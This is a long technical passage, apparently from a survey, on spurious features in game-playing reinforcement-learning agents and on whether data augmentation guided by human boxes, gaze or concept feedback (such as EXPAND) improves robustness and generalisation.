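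A comparison across algorithms avoids the problem of time. Guo and colleagues took trained agents from six algorithms other than PPO, including DQN and A2C, and found an average correlation of 0.63 between score and similarity over five games. The correlation was 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man and only 0.30 in Frostbite. For this comparison they cropped the score display out of the image, because networks that output Q-values attend to it. Cropping made the comparison fairer, but it also removed a likely spurious feature, since Atrey and colleagues had shown in Amidar that changing the displayed score harms an agent's play. The result therefore doesn't show whether agents that resemble people more rely less on the displayed score.

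Guo and colleagues also looked at 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's map was less like the human one in these frames than in ordinary play, and in one example the agent failed to attend to an approaching enemy. They interpret this as a failure of perception. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the two maps were more alike before the agent lost a life. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent attended to the ghost about to catch it and ran into it anyway, which suggests a bad decision instead. The maps may also have been more alike because any player, good or bad, attends to a ghost at close range. Attending to the right object doesn't guarantee the right action, so human-like saliency is weak evidence of a sound policy.

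### What gaze misses and what it picks up

A gaze mask can leave out a relevant feature, such as the oxygen bar in the submarine game Seaquest. The player dies when the oxygen runs out, yet Guo and colleagues found that people rarely attended to the bar unless it was nearly empty, while agents trained to value the distant future did attend to it. People remember roughly how much oxygen is left between glances. A player who checked the bar five seconds ago is still using that information, but the formula above gives the glance a weight of practically zero. Comparing the agent's attention map with the human gaze map would therefore wrongly flag the bar as a possible spurious feature.

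Peripheral vision probably causes similar gaps. Guo and colleagues note that players rarely look at the figure they control, presumably because they know where it is. This varies with the game and the moment, since their example frames from Freeway, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man do show human attention on the player's figure. Still, a gaze mask that leaves out the figure would be a serious problem for augmentation, because a policy needs the figure's position to play well.

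Eyes also go to things that don't matter. The theoretical case for gaze in Banayeeanzade and colleagues assumes that irrelevant factors have no influence on it. In the notation used earlier for robust policies, with $u$ for the relevant factors, $v$ for the others and $g$ for the gaze,

$$P(g \mid do(u, v)) = P(g \mid do(u, v')).$$

They acknowledge that this isn't always true, because experts get distracted as well. Discarding episodes in which the expert was distracted helps with obvious cases, such as looking away from the road at an advertisement, but not with a feature that the expert uses as a shortcut. A player who has learned to rely on the computer opponent's paddle will look at it and still play well, so the episode will pass every quality check.

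Their main test in Atari may also make the assumption look safer than it is. To confuse the policy, they added a marker of the previous action to the training images. If they added it after recording, as their description suggests, the players could not have looked at it. A distractor visible during play would be a harder test.

Gaze can also vary between people, and in the same person from one moment to the next. Players often watch only a few of many identical objects, and nothing in the image determines which ones. The gaze predictor's correlation of 0.56 reflects both this variation and the network's errors, and the number alone doesn't separate them. The large dataset has four players and the Enduro study has three trainers, which gives little basis for estimating how much a mask would change with a different annotator. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In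 Atari Games* includes a gating network that controls when the agent uses the predicted gaze, since gaze isn't always helpful.

Boxes and clicks avoid some of these problems, because a person can mark an oxygen bar without looking at it constantly. But an object can be marked too early. When a trainer marks a car in Enduro, the mark also covers up to two seconds beforehand, when the car may have been too far away to matter.

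### Patterns that nobody can mark

A careful annotator with unlimited time still can't mark what people can't see. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for such patterns in agents trained with Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on six Atari games. The method takes one frame and searches for the smallest change to its pixels that makes the agent choose a different action. It then adds this same change to every frame of a new game. As a control, Korkmaz added random noise of the same overall size. The damage is

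$$\text{impact} = \frac{S_{\max} - S_{\text{changed}}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the agent's normal score and $S_{\min}$ is its score when it takes the worst action at every step.

One search method found changes with an impact ranging from 0.52 in Time Pilot to 1.0 in Pong, while the impact of random noise never exceeded 0.08. A second method was much less consistent, with an impact of 0.02 in James Bond and 0.12 in BankHeist. Changes computed in one game often harmed agents in another, and they even worked on agents trained to resist such changes. For example, a change computed from an ordinary Crazy Climber agent reduced a resistant agent's performance in Pong by 66 per cent.

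Korkmaz attributes this to non-robust features in the games, which are patterns that help predict the right action but that people can't perceive and a tiny alteration can destroy. The main support is that the change often pushes the agent towards one particular action. In Crazy Climber, 71 per cent of the altered choices went to the same action.

These experiments show that policies respond to changes people wouldn't notice, but they are only suggestive evidence of how much policies use invisible patterns in unaltered frames. Korkmaz also proves that even a linear policy has directions in which a small change does a lot of damage. If such a policy scores each action by multiplying the pixels by a set of weights, adding a faint copy of one action's weights to every frame will favour that action, even if the weights pick out only the ball and the paddles.

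A mask records where an object is, but not which of its properties matter. A person who marks the ball means its position, but the policy may respond to the ball's exact brightness or to a faint pattern inside the same mask. The DQN and PPO agents had this kind of problem in Breakout, where their scores collapsed when the paddle and ball turned red. Any reasonable annotator would have marked both objects, so altering the rest of the image would not have helped.

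### The Pong mask

For most of their experiments, Guan and colleagues replaced the human trainer with a script, which let them run many comparisons with consistent marks. In Pong, the script marked the ball and both paddles. This seemed a natural choice in 2020, years before Delfosse and colleagues reported that agents rely on the opponent's paddle.

The table shows how the choice of mask affects the search for candidates. The saliency shares are invented, and the remaining 5 per cent is on the background. In the last column, the player follows the ball with their eyes while both paddles are far from it.

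| Object | Share of saliency | Script's boxes | Boxes on ball and green paddle only | Gaze on the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 35% | marked | marked | marked |
| Agent's green paddle | 25% | marked | marked | candidate |
| Opponent's brown paddle | 25% | marked | candidate | candidate |
| Score digits | 10% | candidate | candidate | candidate |

The script's boxes leave only the score display to investigate. Blüml and colleagues noted that the saliency maps of real Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles. An agent's map would therefore match this mask almost perfectly, yet the agents still lost badly when the opponent's paddle froze.

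Human-guided augmentation with this mask would never alter the brown paddle. It would therefore leave the correlation between the paddle and the ball as strong as in ordinary training, though it would not create the shortcut.

Gaze would flag the opponent's paddle only some of the time, and it would also flag the agent's own paddle. With the wide spots that Banayeeanzade and colleagues used for other games, a paddle 10 pixels from the ball has a mask value of 0.80 when the player is looking at the ball, so the mask would cover the opponent's paddle whenever the ball comes close to it.

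A better mask would depend on the situation. The script already worked this way in Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge, where it marked enemies only if they were near the agent. In Pong, it could mark the opponent's paddle only while the ball is moving towards the opponent. The paddle would then be outside the mask while the ball approaches the agent, which is when the shortcut operates. But a strong player may want to see the opponent at that moment to aim the return away from it. An annotator can't protect this skill and remove the shortcut with the same box, because both depend on the paddle's position.

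## How does augmentation guided by human marks work?

Human-guided augmentation copies an image, changes how everything outside the marked region looks, and trains the policy to treat each copy like the original. EXPAND, the box-drawing method from Guan and colleagues, does this in reinforcement learning.

### Collecting and reusing the judgements

EXPAND is built on a DQN agent with some standard improvements, which plays the game and learns from reward as usual. After every fourth game (every tenth in the study with people), the software shows the trainer the latest game. The trainer labels actions as good or bad, draws the boxes and can skip any frame.

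Each judgement becomes a record of the state $s$ (a stack of four frames), the action $a$, the verdict and the boxes. The records go into a feedback buffer that holds up to 50,000 of them, separate from the replay buffer for the agent's ordinary experience. After every four steps of play, the network gets one update on 64 ordinary experiences and then one on 64 records. The network can therefore train on the same judgement many times.

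The first of these updates uses only the game's reward and unaltered images. The marks affect the network only through the second.

To learn from the verdicts, EXPAND compares the judged action with the action that the agent currently prefers:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q(s,a').$$

This advantage is zero for the agent's first choice and negative for every other action, unless there is a tie. If the trainer calls an action good, it should be the first choice, so the loss is the remaining gap:

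$$L_A^{\text{good}} = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a).$$

If the trainer calls an action bad and it is currently the first choice, the loss is

$$L_A^{\text{bad}} = Q(s,a) - \Big(\max_{a' \neq a} Q(s,a') - l_m\Big),$$

with a margin $l_m$ of 0.05. A bad action that is not the first choice has no loss.

Suppose the Q-values for "up", "down" and "stay" are 2, 1 and 0. If the trainer calls "down" good, the loss is 1. If the trainer calls "up" bad, the loss is 2 − (1 − 0.05) = 1.05. Guan and colleagues write that the margin forces a bad action's Q-value to be at least 0.05 below that of the best alternative. In the formula as printed, though, the loss drops to zero as soon as any other action overtakes the bad one, so a much smaller gap would be enough. This probably makes little difference in practice.

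### Blurring what the trainer did not mark

The verdicts contain no information about which part of the picture justified them, which is why EXPAND also needs the boxes. Let $M$ be the box mask (1 inside, 0 outside), let $x$ be a frame, and let $G(x)$ be a copy of the whole frame under a Gaussian blur. The paper prints the altered frame as

$$\phi(x, M) = x \odot (1 - M) + G(x) \odot M.$$

This contradicts the paper's own text. Inside a box $M$ is 1, so the formula picks the blurred pixel, and outside it picks the original one. Read literally, it blurs the ball and leaves the scenery sharp. The correct form for EXPAND is

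$$\phi(x, M) = x \odot M + G(x) \odot (1 - M).$$

The mistake seems to come from an earlier workshop paper. In *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020) took the formula from Greydanus and colleagues' saliency method, where the mask marks the spot to blur. They state that inverting the mask blurs the irrelevant regions. The later paper kept the formula but left out the inversion. Its example image, from a small taxi game, shows a sharp taxi and passenger on a blurred background, so the error is probably only in the printed equation.

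Implementing the printed version would train the network to pick the same action when the ball is blurred and the scenery isn't, which could make it rely more on the scenery. In image classification, *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) deliberately removes the main object from pictures and keeps the background, but uses these pictures to break the link between the background and the label.

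EXPAND makes five copies of each judged state. The blur filter is 5 pixels wide with a standard deviation of 2, 5 or 10, or 11 pixels wide with a standard deviation of 5 or 10. These settings are less varied than they look, because a filter that narrow cuts off most of a wide Gaussian and comes close to a plain average. A single pixel of brightness 1 on a black background drops to 0.063, 0.043 and 0.041 under the three narrow filters, and to 0.012 and 0.009 under the two wider ones. This may partly explain why going from 5 copies to 12 improved learning only slightly.

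### Two ways to use the copies

EXPAND first recomputes the advantage loss for each blurred copy of the frame, using the trainer's original judgment of the action. If moving up was good in the real frame, it should still be good when the scenery is blurred.

It then adds an invariance loss, which penalises any difference between the Q-values for the original state $s$ and for its copies $f_1(s), \dots, f_g(s)$:

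$$L_I = \operatorname{mean}_{i,\,a}\, \big|Q(f_i(s), a) - Q(s, a)\big|.$$

The mean runs over all $g$ copies and all the actions. The total loss for the second update is

$$L_F = 1.0\, L_A + 0.1\, L_I,$$

where $L_A$ includes both the original states and the copies.

The two losses respond to different changes. Suppose again that the Q-values are 2, 1 and 0 and that "up" is good. If blurring the score digits raises all three values by 1, the agent's choice stays the same and the advantage loss is zero, but the invariance loss is 1, which adds 0.1 to the total. If blurring the scenery changes the values to 1, 2 and 0, the agent would move down. The advantage loss is then 1 and the invariance loss is 0.67, so the total is about 1.07. The combined loss mainly penalizes changes in Q-values that would alter the agent's play, but the invariance loss also discourages changes that would not.

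In their workshop paper, Guan and colleagues give the invariance loss a small weight of 0.1 because the network could minimise it by giving every action the same Q-value in every state. The policy that always takes one action has the same problem, since it is perfectly robust but useless. The later paper takes the 0.1 from earlier work on augmentation and does not report tuning either that value or the 1.0.

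That earlier work, DrAC, also adds an invariance loss to reinforcement learning, but it alters images without human marks. Ma and colleagues describe DrAC as penalising the difference between the policy's action probabilities for the original and altered images, and the squared difference between the two estimates of future return. They also warn that strong alterations can make Q-value estimates noisier and training less stable. EXPAND should be somewhat protected from this because it doesn't use altered images in the reward update.

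### Content, style and interventions

EXPAND's justification comes from a causal model in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020), which studies how networks can learn useful features from unlabeled images. In this model, two groups of hidden factors produce each image. Content determines the right answer, and style is everything else. When a network has to tell dogs from giraffes, the parts of the animal are content, while the background, lighting and camera lens are style.

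Content and style correspond to the relevant factors $u$ and the other factors $v$ in the definition of a robust policy. If $a^*$ is the best action, the model implies that

$$P(a^* \mid u,\, do(v)) = P(a^* \mid u,\, do(v')),$$

so setting the style to any new value leaves the best action unchanged. This is a claim about the task. The policy may still violate it, and training on altered copies is meant to give the policy the same property.

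Researchers cannot directly change the style factors in a photograph, so Mitrovic and colleagues use augmentation to imitate that intervention. They note that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines which aspects count as style. Training with random rotations, for example, treats orientation as style, which would be wrong for a game in which the agent steers. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) similarly states that choosing permissible transformations requires knowledge of the domain.

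With uniform augmentation, someone decides once for all images what counts as content, so the alterations have to be safe everywhere in the picture. Guan and colleagues argue that this is why reinforcement learning had mostly used mild alterations such as random cropping. In EXPAND, the trainer decides what counts as content frame by frame, so the rest of the image can be altered much more strongly.

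Guan and colleagues adopt Mitrovic and colleagues' assumption that content and style are independent. This is awkward because a spurious feature is by definition correlated with good actions. In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so if the ball is content and the paddle is style, the two are not independent.

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows that the argument does not need this assumption. In the paper's model, style may depend on content, and an altered copy is a counterfactual, showing how the same image would have looked if only its style had been different. Style and content may therefore be correlated in the original images, as long as the alteration breaks the correlation.

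They also prove that training can separate content from style if content stays the same in every copy, every style factor has some chance of changing, and each image corresponds to exactly one combination of factors. Given unlimited data, a network then keeps all the content and none of the style if it gives matching outputs for an original and its copy while spreading its outputs over different images as evenly as possible. The spreading prevents the network from giving the same output for every image. In EXPAND, the reward and the trainer's verdicts have to prevent this instead.

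EXPAND's blur doesn't meet the theorem's condition on style factors. It leaves large plain areas unchanged, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to ignore their colour.

A simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues also helps with interpreting trained networks. They generated data from five content numbers and five style numbers, trained a network on pairs of originals and altered copies, and then tried to predict both groups of numbers from the network's output. Content was almost perfectly predictable throughout ($R^2$ of 0.98 or more, where 1 is perfect). For style, $R^2$ was 0.07 when all the numbers were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content. When style depends on content, any output that contains the content can also be used to predict the style well. So being able to predict the height of the opponent's paddle from a Pong network's internal activity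 doesn't show that the policy relies on the paddle.

### The two-number image with altered copies

In the earlier example, the image was $(s, 3s)$ and the right output was $s$. Gradient descent from zero ended at weights of $(0.1, 0.3)$, so 90 per cent of the output came from the background. Now suppose that $s$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. We copy each image, keeping $s$ but setting the background to 3 or −3 with equal probability, independently of $s$. The right output for the copy is still $s$.

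Half the squared error, averaged over the copies, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w_1 - 1)^2 + 9 w_2^2\big].$$

At $(0.1, 0.3)$, the trained policy has zero error on the originals but an error of 0.81 on the copies. A policy that always outputs zero would do better on the copies, with an error of 0.5. Only $(1, 0)$ has no error on either kind of image.

If training continues from $(0.1, 0.3)$ on an equal mix of originals and copies, with the same step size of 0.05, the weights reach about $(0.56, 0.08)$ after 20 steps and $(0.98, 0.004)$ after 100. This is much slower than the original training, in which the error halved at every step. The output on unaltered images also gets worse for a while, and is only $0.8s$ after 20 steps, because the policy stops using the background faster than it learns to use the object.

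An invariance loss alone would not determine $w_1$. The outputs for an original and its copy differ by $w_2$ times the change in the background, so the loss is zero whenever $w_2 = 0$, even if $w_1$ is zero too. Adding the requirement that outputs be correct on the originals again leaves only $(1, 0)$.

The result depends on the mask:

- If the mask wrongly includes the background, the copies are identical to the originals. Nothing changes, and the weights stay at $(0.1, 0.3)$.
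- If the mask is empty, the copies have a random object as well as a random background, and nothing in them predicts $s$. The best compromise over originals and copies is $(1/3, 1/9)$. It gives only two thirds of the right output on an original, and half of that comes from the background.
- If the mask covers the background and omits the object, the best weights are $(0, 1/3)$. Training has then taught the policy to use only the background.

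Now suppose the policy sees the object imperfectly, so that the first entry is $s$ plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. If training uses only originals, the best policy relies entirely on the background, which has no noise. With an equal mix of originals and copies, the best weights are about $(0.75, 0.04)$, and the background still supplies a seventh of the output on originals. Training only on copies would reduce the background's weight to zero.

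*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) comes close to this last option in image classification. It generates images from several separately controlled factors, each with a randomly drawn label, and trains the classifier to predict just one of those labels, so the other factors cannot help. EXPAND never alters the images in its reward update, so the agent may well still rely somewhat on the scenery where the relevant object is hard to see.

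### What to put outside the boxes

In the two-number image, almost any alteration leaves $(1, 0)$ as the only solution, including removing the background, $(s, 0)$, or halving its strength, $(s, 1.5s)$. A real network is more flexible and could learn one rule for originals and another for altered copies, such as "use the scenery unless it is blurred". This would satisfy both of EXPAND's losses, but the policy would still fail when the scenery changed without becoming blurred.

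Ideally, a copy would look like a real image and contain no trace of the old scenery. The common alterations fall short of this in different ways.

| Alteration | What can remain of the old scenery | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Positions, average brightness, plain areas | Unnatural softness, with sharp edges around the boxes |
| Black-out | Nothing | Dark patches that look like objects |
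| Added noise | Most of the scene, if the noise is weak | Speckle, and flicker between frames |
| Another image | Nothing, or a faint version if blended | Irrelevant objects, or a second copy of a relevant one |
| Inpainting | Whatever the generating model can infer | Plausible but wrong details |

Guan and colleagues chose blurring because it disturbs objects without introducing new information. They point out that blacking out regions could change the meaning of a scene in which small black blocks represent something. In their taxi game, for example, the destination is a black cell.

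But blurring may leave a spurious feature usable. Suppose the opponent's paddle in Pong is 2 pixels wide and 6 tall, bright on a black background, and outside the mask. EXPAND's five filters would leave its centre with between 11 and 47 per cent of its brightness, and a network could still read the paddle's height from the blurred image. The copies would therefore contain the same link between the paddle and the ball as the originals, though the paddle would be fainter.

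Noise has a similar weakness. Ma and colleagues describe Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, as ways to make networks more robust. A small ball could disappear in the noise, but a large object would usually remain visible. Because the policy receives four frames at once, fresh noise in each frame also looks like movement. Using the same noise or replacement background in all four frames would avoid this flicker.

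Replacing the scenery with part of another image is closest to the coin toss in the example. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* does this for photographs, taking the new background from a picture of a different class. Because that picture contains its own object, the method makes a *tiled* background by finding the largest rectangle that doesn't touch the object and repeating it. Without such a step, a Pong frame with scenery from another game could end up with two balls.

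Blending a random image into the scenery alters it less than replacing it does. Ma and colleagues describe an overlay that combines the observation $o$ with a random photograph $I$ as $\alpha o + (1-\alpha) I$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the original scenery remains at half strength. If the overlay covers the whole frame, it also halves the strength of the relevant objects, which a mask would prevent.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the region with something plausible. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) compared ways of filling randomly removed pixels in 1,000 photographs and measured how much probability a trained classifier still gave to the right class. That probability stayed much higher with two generative models than with average colours, blurs or random values. The paper attributes the difference to the unnatural look of the simpler fills. This result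 matters less for augmentation than for testing, because a policy that trains on blurred copies will adapt to them, but it does suggest that blurred copies are unlike the images the policy will receive later.

Realistic filling is risky when the scenery is correlated with the marked objects. A model trained on ordinary Pong frames is likely to draw the opponent's paddle level with the ball, which would restore the correlation that the augmented copy was supposed to break.

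Redrawing the unmarked objects somewhere else would probably be the best alteration. The workshop paper by Guan and colleagues describes this as the ideal, with examples such as moving the other passengers in the taxi game or changing the background colour in Pong. They used blurring because such edits can be very difficult even in simulators. This should now be easier for Atari, since HackAtari can overwrite a paddle's position in the game's memory.

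In robotics, people can mark the background physically. In *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers filmed the robot in front of a green screen, then replaced the green with random textures or generated scenes. Masking errors still occur because green objects can be mistaken for the screen, and parts of the room outside the screen stay unchanged. The success rate rose as the screen covered more of the view. In tests with different kinds of object, performance with cups dropped slightly, and the researchers suspect that the strong augmentation made shapes harder to recognise. Keeping every relevant pixel intact may therefore not be enough if the new surroundings obscure an object's outline.

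### Light and colour inside the boxes

A mask divides the image into regions, but content and style can both affect the same pixel. The ball's brightness in Pong depends on its position, which is content, and on the display's colours, which are style. Mitrovic and colleagues list lighting as style, but a lamp also lights the objects inside the boxes.

Human-guided augmentation never changes the marked pixels, so the policy never trains on a marked object under different light. In the two-number example, suppose that dimmer light halves both entries. The policy with weights $(1, 0)$ then outputs $0.5s$, which is wrong even though the policy does not use the background. More copies with new backgrounds would not have revealed the problem. The same limit applies to the Breakout agents that failed when the paddle and ball turned red.

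Another experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows how strongly a network can encode a property that augmentation never alters. They trained networks without labels on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, using different augmentations. With small random crops alone, the network's output predicted the background colour perfectly ($R^2$ of 1.00) but identified the object only 14 per cent of the time, which is about chance. When they added random colour changes, the output identified the object perfectly and $R^2$ for the background colour fell to 0.02. A reinforcement learning agent is unlikely to fail this badly, because its reward encourages it to track the objects, but the reward does not encourage it to ignore a colour that never varies.

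The obvious remedy is to vary brightness and colour inside the boxes too. Ma and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including randomly shifting brightness, contrast and saturation, and passing the image through a convolutional layer with random weights. One could alter the marked objects mildly and everything else more strongly.

For this, the trainer would have to specify which properties of each object are relevant, because a box shows only where the object is. In the taxi game, the passengers are dots of different colours and the agent has to pick up the right one, so changing a passenger's colour could change the task. The ball in Breakout would also get a box, but its colour doesn't matter.

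## Does augmentation guided by human marks improve generalisation?

It is still mostly unknown whether augmentation guided by human marks improves generalisation in agents that learn from reward. Agents trained with EXPAND, the box-drawing method, learned faster than agents that got no marks, but they were tested in the games they had trained on. Evidence about performance on changed images comes mainly from imitation learning and image classification, where altering the irrelevant regions usually helps, though the size of the benefit varies a lot.

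### What EXPAND's experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on Pixel-Taxi, a small taxi game, and on four Atari games. The passengers in Pixel-Taxi start in random cells, so the agent can't memorise where to find the right one. The Atari games were Pong, Asterix, a version of Enduro cut to 1,000 steps, and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

In the main comparison, scripts drew the boxes, and a network that had already mastered the game supplied the verdicts on the agent's actions. Each method ran with five random seeds. The two main baselines learned from reward and verdicts but not boxes. DQN-Feedback is EXPAND without the augmentation, and DQN-TAMER is an earlier method that combines verdicts with reward.

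In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND reached a near-optimal policy with 35 per cent less experience. In Enduro, it consistently scored above 60 after 80,000 samples, while DQN-TAMER needed 120,000. It also scored considerably higher than DQN-TAMER in Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge. However, it did no better than DQN-Feedback in Montezuma's Revenge, so the human-marked boxes didn't improve performance in that game.

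Guan and colleagues also report a saving of over 30 per cent in human feedback. This is the same result as the saving in games, because the scripts gave feedback at fixed intervals.

Removing either the advantage loss or the invariance loss, both of which use the blurred copies, slowed learning, but both reduced versions still learned significantly faster than DQN-Feedback and ended near the optimum.

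Altering the whole frame did not help, and in some tasks it made learning worse. Guan and colleagues tested this by replacing EXPAND's selective blur with either a blur of the entire image or random cropping. The whole-image blur used a filter 23 pixels wide on an 84-pixel frame, so a small ball would almost disappear, and the network had to learn the trainer's feedback from an image that lacked the main reason for it. The result supports the idea that augmentation should leave the relevant pixels unchanged.

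The test of random cropping is less convincing. Cropping shifted the picture by at most 4 pixels, and only in frames the trainer had judged. Methods known for random cropping apply it to all of the agent's experience, which is far more data.

The study with people used only Enduro, with three runs per method. EXPAND clearly outscored DQN-Feedback, even though its trainers gave fewer judgements. This is encouraging, but it is too little evidence to tell how well the method works with people in general.

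These experiments measured learning speed and score in the training games. They did not test performance under a visual shift or whether the finished policies relied less on the scenery. Ma and colleagues' survey uses EXPAND as its example of how human guidance could make strong augmentation safe. They are interested in strong augmentation largely because it may improve generalisation, so a reader could easily assume that EXPAND has been shown to generalise better.

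Learning speed does not reliably predict robustness. *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model* (Wang, Ze and colleagues, 2023) compares several reinforcement learning methods on simulated control tasks. It shows training curves for four tasks from the main benchmark, and all the methods learned those tasks at about the same speed. After the colours changed, however, scores in the benchmark's walking task ranged from 168 to 895.

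Their own method also uses human marks. For each task, a person outlines the relevant objects in one image and marks three points on each object. A segmentation network then finds the same objects in every frame and removes everything else, during both training and testing. In the walking task with changed colours, this raised the score of DrQ-v2, which trains with small random image shifts, from 168 to 805. Adding it to PIE-G, which starts from a pretrained image network, raised the score only from 884 to 895. With videos playing in the background, the method averaged 770 over eight tasks, 44 per cent more than PIE-G.

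So human marks can help a reward-trained agent cope with new backgrounds. But this method filters out the background before the policy receives the image, so the policy never has to learn to ignore it, and the filter has to keep working after training. We can't infer from this result what augmentation would achieve.

### Covering the scoreboard in Sonic

Song and colleagues hid a single feature to change what an agent could learn from. They trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic, with reward for moving right, and tested them on 11 other levels. An agent that saw only the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. The display therefore contained enough information to succeed in training, though this doesn't show how much the ordinary agents used it.

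They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 (about 8 per cent) for the standard Atari network and from 1,130 to 1,250 (about 11 per cent) for IMPALA. These gains were two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a mark on an irrelevant region can improve a reward-trained agent's performance in new levels. However, the researchers chose the region themselves, and it was the same in every frame. The rectangle also removed the scoreboard from the training images, whereas augmentation would have shown the agent many different scoreboards and taught it to ignore them. Song and colleagues mention the rectangle only for training. If the scoreboard was visible in the test, the agents also faced an unfamiliar display in that corner, and the gain could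 understate the benefit.

Covering the scoreboard closed only about 2 to 3 per cent of the gap to 5,000, if training and test rewards are on the same scale. The new levels have new layouts, which would lower the score even of an agent that used no spurious features. With the timer covered, an agent could also still have used the clouds.

### Asking users which concepts are irrelevant

A person who draws a box around a mug can't indicate that the mug's position matters but its material doesn't. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, therefore ask people about concepts, such as the colour of a particular object. Their example is a household robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when it has to fetch a glass one.

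The user watches the failure and demonstrates the right behaviour once. The software then looks for the smallest change to the scene after which the policy would have acted almost as the user did. In symbols, it minimises the number of changed concepts subject to

$$|a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^{h}| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

where $a_t^{h}$ is the user's action and $a_t^{\text{cf}}$ is the policy's action in the changed scene. The user might see, for example, that the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug. If the user answers that the material shouldn't matter, the software copies the demonstration with every possible material, keeps the actions the same, and fine-tunes the policy on the copies by supervised learning. No reward is involved, and the original policies also learned from demonstrations.

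Peng and colleagues tried this in two simple navigation games and in VIMA, a simulated robot arm that places objects on a target. VIMA has 29 shapes and 81 colours, so a single object can take 2,349 forms. If a user says that only the colour is irrelevant, 81 copies are enough, so human knowledge could save a lot of training data.

Twenty people each worked through 12 tasks, which gave 240 responses. They first explained a failure from the robot's behaviour alone, then answered again after seeing the altered scene in which it succeeded. They identified the cause significantly more accurately the second time in all three environments, with the largest improvement in VIMA. The paper calls the study between-subject, but everyone answered both times according to its description of the procedure, so some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt.

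When the proposed change mattered for the task, people correctly said so 79 per cent of the time. In the other 21 per cent of cases, they would have taught the policy to ignore something it needed.

A small pilot gives more reason to be careful with human marks. Five people tried to name the relevant concepts in VIMA without seeing any altered scenes, and none did better than chance. Two named too many concepts because they were unsure what would affect the robot, and three named too few because they didn't imagine how the scene could vary. For instance, when the task was to put an object on a blue pan, the three named the target's colour but not its shape, since the target in front of them was already a pan. A trainer who only watches ordinary games might make similar mistakes when drawing boxes.

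For the fine-tuning test, Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what to vary:

- all concepts at random
- the concepts people named from the behaviour alone
- the concepts people named after seeing the altered scene
- always the correct concept

More accurate choices of which concept to vary made fine-tuning more efficient. The paper plots the success rates but doesn't give them in the text, so the size of the effect is hard to quote. The two human conditions were simulated. The software varied the correct concept at the rate people had identified it and otherwise chose at random, so no policy was trained on any individual's answers.

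The random condition is valuable because it separates the effect of people's knowledge from the effect of more varied images, which EXPAND's experiments don't do as cleanly. But the test measures adaptation to a change that has already happened. The fine-tuning data include a demonstration from the new scene and copies with every value of the chosen concept, so the policy has trained on the colours or shapes that appear in the test.

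### New backgrounds in photographs

The most detailed comparison between accuracy under distribution shift and reliance on the background comes from image classification. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021), Chang, Adam and Goldenberg altered the regions outside human annotations in three datasets and trained each classifier with three seeds.

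ImageNet-9 contains photographs of nine kinds of object. One of its test sets places every object on a background from the next class in the list. The altered copies for this dataset were made using object outlines, which are more precise than boxes. Waterbirds combines pictures of birds with separate backgrounds. In training, 95 per cent of water birds appear on water and 95 per cent of land birds on land, and the hardest test reverses the pairing. The third dataset contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and includes a test on pictures from locations that don't appear in the training data.

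The table gives percentage accuracy for the first two datasets and AUC for the cameras. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks the right class above the wrong ones.

| Training | ImageNet-9, original | ImageNet-9, next class's background | Waterbirds, usual pairing | Waterbirds, reversed | Cameras, known places | Cameras, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.0 | 47.5 | 98.4 | 76.1 | 82.1 | 70.2 |
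| Background pixels shuffled | 83.5 | 53.3 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 70.8 |
| Background replaced by noise | 83.2 | 53.0 | 98.4 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 70.9 |
| Object removed by inpainting | 80.5 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 70.1 |
| Label smoothing, no marks | 82.9 | 48.5 | 98.4 | 78.7 | 81.2 | 67.8 |

Shuffling the background or replacing it with noise counts here as human-guided augmentation. Both gained roughly 4 to 6 points in the two tests that broke the link between object and background, which are mainly correlation shifts. At new camera locations, where the backgrounds were new to the classifier, they gained less than a point, which is smaller than the variation between runs. The method seems to have helped much more with the broken correlations, though the wildlife pictures are also harder in other ways.

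The type of alteration matters too. When Chang and colleagues changed the background in the way that most confused the classifier, accuracy on the reversed Waterbirds was 69.3 per cent, lower than with plain training.

Some of the gain may have little to do with the marks. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less confident, uses no marks, yet it added 2.6 points on the reversed Waterbirds, compared with 3.5 for shuffling the background.

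Chang and colleagues also measured reliance on the background directly. They replaced each object's background with one from the next class and recorded how much the predicted probability of that class rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points after plain training, 9.2 after training with shuffled backgrounds, and 7.4 after training with the object removed. Shuffling gave higher accuracy on changed backgrounds than removing the object (53.3% against 50.0%), but it reduced reliance much less.

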